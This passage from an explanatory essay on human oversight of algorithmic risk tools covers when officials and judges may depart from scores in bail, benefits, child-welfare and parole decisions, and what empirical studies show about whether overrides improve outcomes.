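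*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests for Article 14, ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The eight-second official could pass a checklist by having a manual, a training certificate and a reject button. An experiment would be harder to pass. The office could plant 50 files with a known error among the ordinary ones, keep the results from affecting any real claimant, and count how many errors its officials catch. If they catch only three, the reject button is preventing few errors.

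More training won't help officials who have no time to use it. In an office that makes 50,000 decisions a year, reviewing each one for eight seconds takes 111 hours, and reviewing each for four minutes takes about 3,330 hours, or two full-time jobs. If the office budgets only 111 hours, its officials can spend an average of eight seconds on each decision.

### Five grounds for departing from an output

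An official who has enough time and reads the whole file must still judge whether anything in it justifies departing from the output. The table lists five possible grounds for doing so, with the response that fits each.

| Ground | Response in the case | When to change or withdraw the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong input:** a recorded fact is false or does not meet the tool's definition | Correct it and recalculate | The same error keeps recurring |
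| **Outside the intended use:** nobody built or tested the tool for this kind of person or decision | Disregard the output | The agency routinely uses the tool this way |
| **Unseen fact:** something relevant is not among the tool's inputs | Weigh it with the score, and override if it is strong enough | The fact is common enough to record and test as a new input |
| **Legal aim:** the law pursues an aim that the score omits or contradicts | Use the score only for what it predicts, and depart from the recommendation as far as the other aim requires | The conflict arises in every case of a certain kind |
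| **General distrust:** the decision-maker doubts the tool as a whole | None, without something more specific | Tests confirm the doubt |

### A wrong input, and the rest of the Mercedes ruling

Disregarding an output is easiest to defend when an input was wrong, because the decision-maker doesn't have to dispute the tool's design. In Jonathan Mercedes's drug case, for example, a pending charge was miscounted.

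The judge seems to have caught the mistake without having New Jersey's definition of a pending charge in front of him. He noted that Mercedes had not been "out on release", which is one of the definition's conditions. He also said there was no evidence that Mercedes knew about the charge, but the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that the definition doesn't depend on what the defendant knew. If Mercedes had known he was wanted, a judge could have considered that separately as a sign of risk. The courts' administrative office later posted the definition on its website, an easy change that makes judges more likely to correct such mistakes accurately.

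The justices were less satisfied with the rest of the judge's reasoning. Mercedes had two convictions for distributing drugs near a school, for offenses on March 15 and April 10, 2010. The judge treated them as one because Mercedes was sentenced for both on the same day. This didn't affect the score, since the PSA counts only one nonviolent felony-level conviction however many there are. The judge therefore had reason to pay attention to the second conviction, which the tool had left out.

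The score also left out detail about missed court dates. Mercedes had missed one in the previous two years and eight between 2010 and 2014. The PSA adds a single point for older missed dates, whether there was one or eight. The judge could have considered the full pattern, which the justices found troubling, but he apparently gave it little weight. The facts a tool misses can count against a defendant as well as in their favor, although people usually defend human judgment as a way to protect defendants from harsh scores.

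In the drug case, the judge doubted whether Mercedes knew what was in the car's hidden compartment, which bears on guilt. He also doubted the informant whose tip had led police to the car. The justices held that doubts about the informant were no reason to discount the evidence at a detention hearing, because an informant's reliability affects whether the search was lawful and normally comes up later, in a motion to exclude what the police found. In the shooting case, the victim had picked Mercedes out of a photo array. The judge reported "very significant issues" with the identification but did not explain them, and the justices wanted at least a brief explanation on the record.

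A higher court in New Jersey can't replace a detention decision just because it would have decided differently. It asks whether the judge relied on something impermissible or irrelevant, failed to consider a relevant factor, or made a clear error in judgment. The justices could not tell how the mistakes had affected the ruling, so they sent it back. In the drug case, the judge's decision agreed with the corrected recommendation but still failed on review.

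### Outside the intended use

A decision-maker can't correct an output when the tool wasn't designed for the case. Suppose the benefits office's software was trained on data from claimants with monthly wages, and the applicant is a self-employed carpenter whose income triples every summer. The software treats the gap between declared and reported income as a likely error and adds 35 points to the score. Every input is accurate, but nobody knows what the right score would be. The sensible response is to disregard the score and decide on the basis of the invoices and bank statements.

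This ground is easy to abuse, since everyone is unusual in some way. One safeguard is to ask whether the official could have given the same reason before seeing the output. "This tool has not been tested on self-employed people" meets that standard, because it applies whether the carpenter's score is 20 or 80. An official who calls a case too unusual only after seeing an unwelcome score probably has another reason for disregarding it.

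If a fifth of all claimants are self-employed, the office shouldn't rely on each official to notice the problem. It should keep self-employed people's claims out of the software until someone has tested it on claims like theirs. The same applies when an institution adopts a tool for a purpose its developer didn't intend, as Wisconsin's courts did when they used COMPAS at sentencing. The courts attached warnings, but these leave each judge to deal separately with a problem that is the same in every case.

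### Meehl's broken leg

The best-known argument for departing from a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who generally favored formulas over expert judgment. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he imagined a sociologist whose equation gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight. Any sensible person would abandon the equation after learning that the professor had just broken his leg.

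The equation has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the data. The sociologist can still use a broken leg confidently as evidence, since anyone can verify it and everyone knows it keeps people at home. A defendant who was in the hospital on the day of a missed hearing is a good legal parallel. So is a defendant who has since become paralyzed, if the question is whether he will commit another burglary.

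Most facts that people bring up at hearings are weaker. A defendant's mother may have come to court, or he may have started a job last week. Such facts are common and their effect is uncertain, so a judge who treats each of them as a broken leg will override the output far too often. We need data to know how often decision-makers are right when they believe they have seen a broken leg, but some arithmetic shows how strong a fact has to be to justify an override.

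### How much the new fact has to change

Suppose a court detains people whose risk of a new offense is at least 20 percent. If it detained 100 people at exactly that risk, it would lock up 80 who would have committed no offense in order to stop 20 who would. A tool estimates the risk at $p$, and the judge then learns a fact the tool did not use. The standard way to combine them is to work with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

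$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = L \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p'$ is the new estimate and $L$ is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the fact is among people who reoffend than among people who don't. To reach a threshold $t$, the fact needs a ratio of

$$L = \frac{t/(1-t)}{p/(1-p)}$$

With a threshold of 20 percent, the top of the fraction is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

| Tool's estimate | Odds | Factor needed to reach 20 percent |
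|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.053 | 4.75 |
| 15 percent | 0.176 | 1.42 |
| 40 percent | 0.667 | 0.375 |
| 61 percent | 1.564 | 0.16 |

Suppose 30 percent of people who reoffend have recently lost their home, compared with 20 percent of those who do not, and the tool has no information about housing. The ratio is 1.5. For a defendant at 15 percent, this raises the risk to almost 21 percent, just enough to cross the threshold. For a defendant at 5 percent, it raises the risk to a little over 7 percent, which is still well below the threshold. The same fact justifies an override in one case and not in the other, so the defendant's housing is a weak reason for an override unless the judge relates it to the score.

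The last two rows concern release. To support releasing someone at 61 percent, roughly New Jersey's rate for its highest new-arrest score, new evidence would have to cut the odds of a new arrest to about a sixth of their original value. Having a supportive mother probably won't lower them that much, but a broken leg might. In Meehl's example, the odds of a trip to the movies start at 9 to 1. If a broken leg divides those odds by a thousand, the chance of the trip falls below 1 percent.

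No judge in New Jersey applies a 20 percent threshold, and a judge can release even a high-risk defendant if an ankle monitor would deal with the risk. Nobody measures likelihood ratios for most courtroom facts. The calculation also assumes that the tool's estimate is accurate for people with that score and doesn't already reflect the new fact. A judge who raises the risk because of a missed court date that the tool has already counted is counting the same evidence twice. Hassan Travis's judge came close to this by considering the robbery charge both directly and through the recommendation.

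Even with invented numbers, the arithmetic is a useful check. Modest new evidence is enough to justify disregarding a score near the threshold, but disregarding an extreme score takes much stronger evidence.

### When the law has another aim

An accurate estimate can still be a bad guide to the decision. For example, an offender's youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more often, but it also makes the offender less blameworthy, which is a reason for a shorter sentence.

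In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) analyzed 4,020 pretrial cases from Broward County, Florida, to find out how much age matters in COMPAS's secret formula. Age alone explained 57 percent of the variation in the score for violent reoffending, while the current charge, juvenile record, earlier arrests and earlier incarceration together explained only about 20 percent. On average, eighteen-year-olds scored twice as high as forty-year-olds. Some of age's apparent effect may reflect inputs missing from the data, such as unemployment, but young defendants still get higher scores.

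Stevenson and Slobogin illustrate the danger with two invented offenders. James is eighteen and faces a charge of marijuana possession, with a similar charge pending and one missed court date. Carl is forty, faces a charge of aggravated assault, and has served two years in prison after convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine. They could well get the same score for violence. A judge who sees only the label "high risk" may take it as a judgment of character. James's youth, which ought to reduce his blame, would then increase it by raising his score. Florida's Supreme Court objected to similar reasoning in *Huckaby v. Florida* (1977). The trial judge in that case had accepted the defendant's mental illness as a reason for leniency but imposed a death sentence partly because of the brutality it had caused.

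How a judge should respond to this depends on the decision. Before trial, James's lower blame hardly matters, because it doesn't make him any less likely to miss a hearing. At sentencing, a judge can accept that he is a high risk and still reject prison because he deserves less punishment. In the odds calculation, this means raising the threshold without changing the estimate.

The conflict arises with nearly every young offender, so it is also a reason to change how the tool presents its results. Stevenson and Slobogin propose that each report name the factors that contributed most to the score. James's report would then list his age, his pending charge and his missed court date, while Carl's would list his violent charge, his violent record and his time in prison. They think a published list of inputs is not enough, because a judge can read that age is one factor among many without realizing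 that it dominates the score. In a survey they cite, only 29 percent of Virginia judges called themselves "very familiar" with their risk tool.

Better reports would help judges weigh youth, but wouldn't make them agree on how much it should count. Stevenson and Slobogin cite a meta-analysis of about 60 studies, of which 57 percent found longer sentences for younger offenders and 40 percent found longer sentences for older ones. A legislature or sentencing commission could reduce the inconsistency by stating in the decision framework how youth should affect the recommendation.

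### General distrust

A judge's belief that a tool is generally inaccurate or unfair, even if correct, is a poor ground for departing from it in a single case, because the objection applies equally to every case. If half the judges in a courthouse ignore the tool and half use it, defendants' freedom will depend partly on which judge hears their case.

If a tool carries no information, the judge should treat everyone as having the average risk until other evidence comes in. Suppose the average is 15 percent, and the tool puts Ana at 5 percent and Ben at 40. A judge who distrusts it completely should move both to 15 percent. Ben drops below the 20 percent threshold for detention, but Ana rises so close to it that the lost home in the earlier example would be enough to detain her. A judge who rejects Ben's score but keeps relying on Ana's doesn't distrust the tool's accuracy. That judge may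 want a higher threshold, which is defensible but needs a different argument.

A specific reason to distrust a tool is more useful than a general one. If a local study shows that the tool overestimates the risk for women by a third, a judge can discount women's scores accordingly and cite the study. The court should also fix the tool, because otherwise only women whose judges know about the study will benefit. If tests show that the tool's scores hardly distinguish people who reoffend from those who don't, it should be withdrawn. Until then, judges have more freedom than agency staff to give the scores little weight, since they routinely decide how much weight to give expert evidence. In New Jersey, though, judges must still consider the tool's recommendation.

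### The rule against fettering discretion

English administrative law, and the law of other countries that share its tradition, has a rule against fettering discretion. When a statute gives an official a choice, the official may not give it up by applying a policy so rigidly that no argument could lead to an exception. An agency therefore may not tell these officials to follow the tool in every case.

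The leading English case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970). The ministry could make grants toward industrial equipment but had a policy of refusing them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed the policy because an authority with many similar applications may adopt something close to a rule, as long as it is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". The ministry had listened to British Oxygen and was still entitled to refuse the grants.

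By this reasoning, an agency may adopt a decision framework and follow it in most cases. But if a person has an unusual circumstance that the framework leaves out and that could change the decision, the agency must give them a way to reach an official who can act on it. An online form that accepts only the tool's inputs would probably break this rule if no official could consider anything else. The rule doesn't apply where the statute itself fixes the result, for instance if everyone over 66 is entitled to a pension and the software only checks dates of birth.

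A related principle bars officials from letting someone else decide for them. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. An official who suspends benefits whenever the software recommends it is doing much the same thing. The US Supreme Court reached a comparable result in *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). The Attorney General had allegedly listed people he wanted deported and circulated the list before an immigration appeals board decided their cases. The Court held that a man on the list was entitled to a chance to prove that the board had not used its own judgment.

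The rule also applies to officials who refuse to use a tool at all. An official who decides never to open a risk report has adopted a rigid policy too, and that policy is unlawful if the law makes the report a relevant consideration.

A breach is difficult to prove because an agency whose officials have followed 10,000 recommendations in a row can reply that nobody raised anything new. The claimant would need evidence that people raised new facts and that the agency ignored them. A good case log could also provide this evidence.

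### One-way overrides

Some agencies let staff override an output in only one direction. The usual example is VioGén, the system Spanish police use to assess the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. Officers fill in a questionnaire, the software assigns a risk level, and the level determines how closely the police protect the woman. Researchers and journalists have reported that, under the 2019 protocol, officers could raise the level but not lower it. Spain introduced a second version of the system in January 2025, so the current rule may differ.

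The case for such a rule is that wrongly lowering the level of protection can lead to a death, which is far worse than using police time on protection that wasn't needed. The rule also protects women from officers who don't believe them or who want to reduce a heavy caseload.

But letting officers only raise the risk level can leave less protection for each woman at high risk. Suppose the police can closely protect 100 women, and the software rates exactly 100 of 1,000 as high risk. Officers then learn that it rated the risk too low in 30 cases and too high in another 30. The high-risk list stays at 100 if they can correct both kinds of error, but it grows to 130 if they can only raise the level, and each woman on it then gets on average 23 percent less protection than planned. The rule therefore works best where the agency has spare capacity, or where officers' reasons for lowering a level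 are usually bad.

The safe direction is much less clear in bail decisions. If judges could override only toward detention, defendants detained because of a wrong score would have no remedy, and in New Jersey the rule would conflict with the presumption of release. A rule that allowed overrides only toward release would fit that presumption better, but if the tool recommended release, the judge would have to ignore facts such as Mercedes's eight older missed court dates.

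A one-way rule is also hard to reconcile with Article 14 of the AI Act, which refers to overriding or reversing an output "in any particular situation". A police force could reply that the words "as appropriate and proportionate" leave room for a limit that protects victims, and no court has decided the question. Either way, a sensible one-way rule would apply only to overrides. An officer who ticks "owns a firearm" by mistake should be able to untick it, even if the risk level then falls.

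## Whether overrides improve decisions

The rules on overrides are based on the assumption that people use overrides well. Supporters say that people catch what a tool misses (the unrecorded facts $U$ in the earlier notation), such as a duplicate wage entry or a defendant's broken leg. Skeptics say that people also add their own errors and prejudices (the noise $\varepsilon$), which is partly why agencies wanted tools. Both exist, so the dispute is over which has the larger effect when a decision goes against a recommendation.

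### Outcomes that nobody observes

Suppose a tool recommends detention for 100 defendants. A judge detains 46 of them and releases the other 54, 11 of whom miss a hearing or are arrested again. To assess these overrides, a researcher would need to know whether the 46 would have done worse if released, but they were in jail. Overrides in the other direction are even harder to assess, because when a judge detains someone the tool would have released, no one can see whether that person would have missed a hearing or been arrested. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes they can record.

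The dispute is over whether judges notice relevant facts that the score omits. A researcher who assumes that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score has already assumed that judges do not. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of 62 bail judges, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) show how much the result depends on what is assumed about detained defendants. The share of judges who did worse than the tool was 0 percent if every detained defendant would have misbehaved, and 98 percent if none would have.

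A second difficulty is the omitted payoff problem described earlier, since a judge may release a high-risk defendant for reasons unrelated to risk.

A third difficulty is that a forecast of what happens after release does not show whether bail or jail would help. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) sorts defendants by what they would do under each decision. Some would reoffend under either decision, some under neither, some only if released without bail, and some only if cash bail were imposed. A risk score estimates only what happens without bail, so it can be equally high for a defendant whom bail would stop and one whom it wouldn't. If a judge releases the second defendant without bail and a new arrest follows, most studies count the override as a mistake, although the recommended bail would not have prevented the arrest.

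### Sixty-two bail judges

The judges worked in a large mid-Atlantic city where the law lets them consider only the risk of a missed hearing or a new arrest, so other aims should affect their decisions less than usual. A locally developed tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6 and recommended detention for anyone with the highest new-arrest score. In 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020, judges overrode 54 percent of recommendations to detain, 12 percent of recommendations to release, and 18 percent of all recommendations.

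A judge may override simply because of a preference for releasing more people than the tool's designers would. To separate that preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

Here $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the people judge $j$ released, and $M_{s(j)}$ is what the rate would have been if the court had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. Suppose a judge releases 80 percent of defendants and 17 percent of them commit misconduct. If the rate would have been 14 percent among the 80 percent with the lowest scores, the judge's discretion raised the misconduct rate by 3 percentage points.

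The second rate includes people the judge detained, so it has to be estimated. Within each shift, the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so few of their outcomes are missing. Angelova and colleagues plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates, fitted a line, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for a range of score cut-offs.

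They estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool at the same release rates. About 69 percent of the judges did worse than if they had released people at random, which means that the people they released were riskier than the average defendant. The remaining 10 percent did better than the tool. The published article reports the same split.

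The estimate for random choice is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from about 42 to 97 percent. The share of judges who beat the tool is also uncertain and could be close to zero. The main result is more robust, since it hardly changed when Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. It is therefore unlikely that the weaker judges were simply concentrating on serious crime.

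The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others and treated the recorded facts in much the same way. The difference seems to lie in the facts the tool left out. Angelova and colleagues built a model that imitated each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the others did worse than the model of theirs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an earlier study by Kleinberg and colleagues, on bail decisions, in which a model of the judges also outperformed the judges.

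The risk reports give some idea of what the better judges noticed. These judges responded more to a violent charge involving an adult victim and to aggravating factors the pretrial officer noted, both of which predicted misconduct. The other judges gave more weight to a missing telephone number or an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct well. They also set cash bail about 10 percentage points more often, although the report had no information on what a defendant could afford. The better judges more often required drug treatment, supervision or no contact with the victim. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, and the others gave more to race.

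Events in other cases also swayed the weaker judges. After they handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by about 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. These other defendants had nothing to do with the crime, and usually the judge hadn't released the person accused of it. The drop is an example of noise in the sense of $\varepsilon$.

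### The trial in Dane County

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoids part of the guesswork. Judges there choose at a first hearing between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In the trial, they received the PSA's scores and recommendation for a random half of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 1,891 first arrests from the trial.

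The trial can't show how many people received cash bail unnecessarily, but it can show whether the PSA changed that number. Let $c$ be the share of defendants given cash bail, and $r$ the share given a signature bond who then face a new arrest. Both are observable. Let $b$ be the unknown share who would face a new arrest if everyone received a signature bond. The share given cash bail unnecessarily is

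$$u = c - (b - r)$$

because $b - r$ is the share given cash bail who would otherwise have faced a new arrest. Random assignment makes $b$ the same in both groups, apart from chance, so it cancels when one group is subtracted from the other:

$$\Delta u = \Delta c + \Delta r$$

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error or in the total. Judges' decisions matched the recommendations more often with the PSA (75.5 percent) than without it (69.9 percent), while the share of defendants given cash bail stayed at about 25 percent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges with the PSA followed it 70 percent of the time, but in the trial's counts, 70 percent is the rate for judges who could not see it.

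The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how it would have performed. The PSA alone would still have produced significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did for new arrests. According to the 2024 version of the paper, its total error rate would also have been significantly higher for missed hearings and violent crime.

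These comparisons partly reflect how strict the recommendations were. The PSA recommended cash bail for about 36 percent of defendants, and the judges imposed it on 25 percent. If about 5 percent of defendants would commit a violent crime, the PSA's recommendations must be "wrong" about violence for at least 31 percent of defendants, while the judges could be wrong for as few as 20 percent. Dane County could reduce this gap by moving a cut-off in its decision framework, without changing any scores. The trial is therefore good evidence against following that county's recommendations automatically, but weaker evidence that judges are better than the PSA at identifying risky defendants.

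Which system is better also depends on how much each error matters. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that judges alone are clearly better than the PSA alone if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data do not show which is better. They also tested Llama 3, an open language model, on the PSA's inputs and found that it, like the PSA, would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did. But Llama 3 dates from 2024, so this result is a poor guide to current models.

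The data cover only about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions and suggested that the recommendations were too severe unless a county considers misconduct very harmful.

### Similar overrides, opposite verdicts

A second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, found a very different pattern of overrides. Imai and colleagues report on 9,855 cases that judges decided from a file, without a hearing. The table shows how often judges in each place departed from a recommendation they had seen. The figures for Dane County and Utah are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

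| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More lenient than a strict recommendation** | 54% | 48% | 16% |
| **Stricter than a lenient recommendation** | 12% | 11% | 72% |

The first two columns are nearly the same. Yet most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the tool, while the judges in Dane County did better than the tool alone. An agency therefore can't tell from its override rate whether it should worry about overrides.

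An override can easily look justified in raw figures like Utah's. Among defendants whom the PSA would have released without bail, and whose judges did not see the PSA, 14.0 percent of those given cash bail were arrested again within two years, compared with 9.8 percent of those released. The judges may have spotted the riskier people, but bail, or the time in jail that followed it, may also have made some people more likely to offend, for instance because they lost a job. Imai and colleagues caution that such raw rates can't show which decisions were correct. Utah's judges decided without a hearing, so the researchers could obtain everything the judges saw, including the police account of the arrest, and use it to compare similar defendants.

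### Child-welfare screeners and wrong scores

The best-known evidence in favor of overrides comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline screeners decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. A tool shows them a risk score, and rejecting certain recommendations requires a supervisor's approval. For a time, a technical fault caused some of the tool's inputs to be miscalculated, so screeners sometimes saw a wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores they saw with the ones the tool should have produced. Screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed approval to override it.

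This is close to the earlier test with planted errors, except that the errors were accidental and the cases were real. It is better evidence about automation bias than an override rate, because the researchers knew which outputs were wrong. The screeners had also changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were not simply ignoring it.

However, a miscalculated score is unusually easy to catch. Screeners hear the allegation and can look up a family's records, so a badly wrong score may conflict with what they already know. Most overrides involve correctly calculated scores, and the study does not show that screeners were right to override those. It also does not show that bail judges, who often have only the tool's report and a police file, could catch miscalculated scores.

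The effect of human discretion on racial disparities varies. A later study of the county's screeners, by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), found a 9 percent difference between the rates at which they chose Black and white children's cases for investigation. The difference would have been 20 percent if the tool had decided alone. In Virginia, by contrast, judges' departures from the sentencing tool disadvantaged Black offenders.

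### Overrides in parole and probation

Prison and probation services have studied overrides for longer than courts have. Their tools usually place people in a risk category, which staff may override if they give a reason. Researchers then check whether the original or the changed category better predicts reoffending. In Ontario, Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) found that overrides made the predictions worse, and that staff were especially likely to raise the category of sexual offenders. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016) found that US federal probation officers almost always used overrides to raise the category, and that the people they moved up reoffended at rates closer to those of their original category than to those of their new one.

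Many specialists conclude that services should keep overrides rare. The results do suggest that officers react to the kind of offense, even when it isn't a sign of high risk. But the method can make a good override look bad. Suppose 40 percent of people in the medium category reoffend, and an officer correctly picks out 20 of them whose risk is 60 percent. The officer moves them to the high category and supervises them closely, which lowers their reoffending rate to 40 percent. That rate matches the medium category's, so the override looks like a mistake.

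*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examines how overrides affected reoffending among people released on parole in Georgia from 2013 to 2015, where a score from 1 to 10 determines the recommended level of supervision. Near the cut-offs between levels, officers raised the level in 1,254 of 8,352 cases and lowered it in 941. Using the random assignment of parolees to officers, Assamidanov and Powell found that raising the level reduced new arrests within three years, while lowering it had no significant effect.

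Neither result shows that the officers were good at prediction. Closer supervision may reduce reoffending by anyone who gets it, so choosing parolees at random could have worked just as well. The officers tended to raise the supervision level for people with more violent convictions but fewer drug and property arrests, who may not have been the most likely to reoffend. The second result is more useful to an agency because it suggests that lowering some levels saved staff time without a detectable rise in crime.

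### Three policies on overrides

One response to this evidence is to restrict overrides. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating decisions at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 cases of misconduct a year in the mid-Atlantic city. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a review of earlier studies, also supports restrictions. It found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

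Angelova and colleagues also point out that the court could release everyone and still have a lower misconduct rate, 14.7 percent compared with 15.9 percent among the people judges released. But the lower rate would apply to more people. Out of 100 defendants, judges released 83, of whom about 13 misbehaved. If the court released all 100, about 15 would misbehave. Whether releasing 17 more people is worth one or two more cases of misconduct is a policy question that neither the judges' skill nor the tool's accuracy can settle.

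Making judges follow more recommendations could also achieve less than the averages suggest. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that just before an election, judges up for reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but misconduct rates hardly changed.

The case for leaving overrides unrestricted rests on evidence from Dane County and Allegheny County, and on the errors that a tool can't detect in its own inputs. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, add some indirect support. They studied 21 magistrates who decided bail in serious misdemeanor cases in Harris County, Texas, and found that a few simple rules could reproduce most of each magistrate's decisions. The researchers then read a sample of hearing records for the decisions that no such rule could explain.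 Every one involved a data error, charges from outside the county that the data lacked, or details particular to the case, all of which automatic rules would have missed. But the researchers did not check whether the magistrates' responses were right, and two magistrates facing similar cases reached the same result only about 55 percent of the time.

A third policy would allow overrides only by people with a good record, or only on grounds with a good record. Judges' skill does seem to last. In the mid-Atlantic city, a judge who looked one percentage point worse than the tool in the first half of the data was on average 0.69 points worse in the second half. This shows that some judges are better than others, but the average judge made only about 110 overrides in the whole period, too few to identify the better judges reliably. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference between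 misconduct rates of 10 and 15 percent takes nearly 700 people in each group. A court that stopped its "worst" judges from overriding the tool would punish some of them for bad luck, and would also interfere with their independence.

Selecting by grounds is more practical because a court can pool the overrides of all its judges. If judges record a reason each time, the court may learn that people released because they have a place in drug treatment do well, and that an out-of-state address is a poor reason to detain. It can then tell every judge. Rare grounds, such as a broken leg, will never come up often enough to judge by results, so the court would still have to allow overrides for specific facts that anyone can verify. Judges might also learn to write down whichever reason has the best record.

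### What would settle the dispute

The first step is to compare people and tools at the same release rate. Angelova and colleagues did this, but the Dane County study compared judges with recommendations that called for cash bail far more often than the judges did. If the PSA still did worse than the judges after the county adjusted its cut-off to match their release rate, the case for leaving overrides unrestricted would be much stronger. If it did better, the problem would be the county's framework, and a new cut-off would help more than a rule about overrides.

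A second test is whether judges' overrides are better when they hear from the defense than when they see only the tool's report. They should be if judges help by noticing unrecorded facts. The mid-Atlantic judges had little chance to discover such facts, because they usually decided before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. A court could randomly assign some cases to longer hearings and compare the results. If longer hearings did not improve the overrides, skeptics would have a much stronger argument for restricting them.

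Even a clear answer about whether overrides improve decisions with one tool would not settle the question for another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools in which the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who misbehaves has a higher score than one who does not, so a coin toss would give 0.5. The same judge could improve on a tool at the bottom of that range and do worse than one at the top. Replacing the tool, moving its cut-off or adding an input also changes which errors are left for people to catch. If a court adds housing to the score, judges who already override because a defendant has lost his home will start counting that fact twice.

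The evidence is thinner for immigration and benefits. Hausman's study of ICE measured how officers responded when the software changed, not whether their overrides were right.

A benefits office can find out whether overrides improve decisions more easily than a court can, because it can still check the facts of a claim after an official has decided it. The office can take a random sample of cases in which its staff and its software disagreed, have someone who knows neither answer investigate each claim, and count how often each was right. If officials were right in 150 of 200 cases, restricting overrides would make decisions worse. If they were right in only 50, the office should find out what those 50 had in common before it restricts other overrides.

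## Explaining a departure, and the pressure to comply

An agency can learn from overrides only if officials record why they made them. Some rules therefore require decision-makers to explain why they departed from a recommendation, but not why they followed one. This one-sided duty produces useful records, but it also makes following the recommendation the easier choice, which matters if the decision-maker is short of time or afraid of blame.

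### New Jersey's written explanations

Under New Jersey's bail statute, New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Notification to eligible defendant by court, conditions of release* (2021), a court whose order is "contrary to a recommendation made in a risk assessment" must explain why in the document that authorizes the defendant's release.

Because the explanation goes in a release document, this sentence of the act doesn't fit cases where a judge orders detention. Another section requires written reasons for every detention order, whether or not it follows the recommendation. The duty is therefore most clearly one-sided when a judge releases the defendant. If the framework recommends monitoring level 2, a judge can order level 2 without comment but must explain an order for level 1 or level 3.

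A judge in Ocean County failed to comply with the act when it was less than a month old. C.W., who was twenty, was charged with attempting to sexually assault a child who lived nearby. He scored 1 for missed hearings and 2 for new arrests, with no violence flag, but the report recommended against release. The judge released him to home detention with electronic monitoring. The order referred to the spoken ruling and gave no further reasons. An appeals court told the judge to supply a written statement. The statement, which arrived two days later, summarized the lawyers' arguments and cited the low scores but did not mention the recommendation.

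In *State of New Jersey v. C.W.* (2017), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, sent the case back to the trial court, holding that a judge may reject a recommendation but may not ignore it. The public defender and the ACLU had argued that a sexual assault charge produced the recommendation automatically. The court could not tell whether this was true, but held that the judge would have to explain the departure either way.

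Giving reasons for rejecting the recommendation was a lot to ask of the judge, because the one-page report had not explained how the framework reached it. The report's wording was also confusing. It advised against release and then listed conditions "if released", and the appeals court suspected that the judge had read these as two equal options. The court administration has since shortened the wording to "No release recommended".

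Even so, the missing explanation mattered. C.W. had spent years in juvenile confinement after violating probation for an earlier sexual offense. The PSA does not count juvenile records, and someone in confinement has little opportunity to miss a court date, so his low scores were weak evidence. The judge had mentioned the juvenile record without explaining why it made no difference.

Six days after C.W.'s hearing, a judge in Passaic County went against the recommendation and released a nineteen-year-old accused of pointing a handgun at someone. The judge wrote "N/A" in the space for the explanation. In *State of New Jersey v. Iyahna Baker* (2017), the Appellate Division upheld the release after finding from a transcript that the judge's spoken reasons were adequate. The Supreme Court of New Jersey sent the case back for a written explanation in a brief order, *State v. Baker* (2017). The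 order doesn't discuss why spoken reasons were insufficient. One practical argument for written reasons is that anyone who reads a release order can see them, whereas the appeals judges received the transcript only after they had agreed to hear the case.

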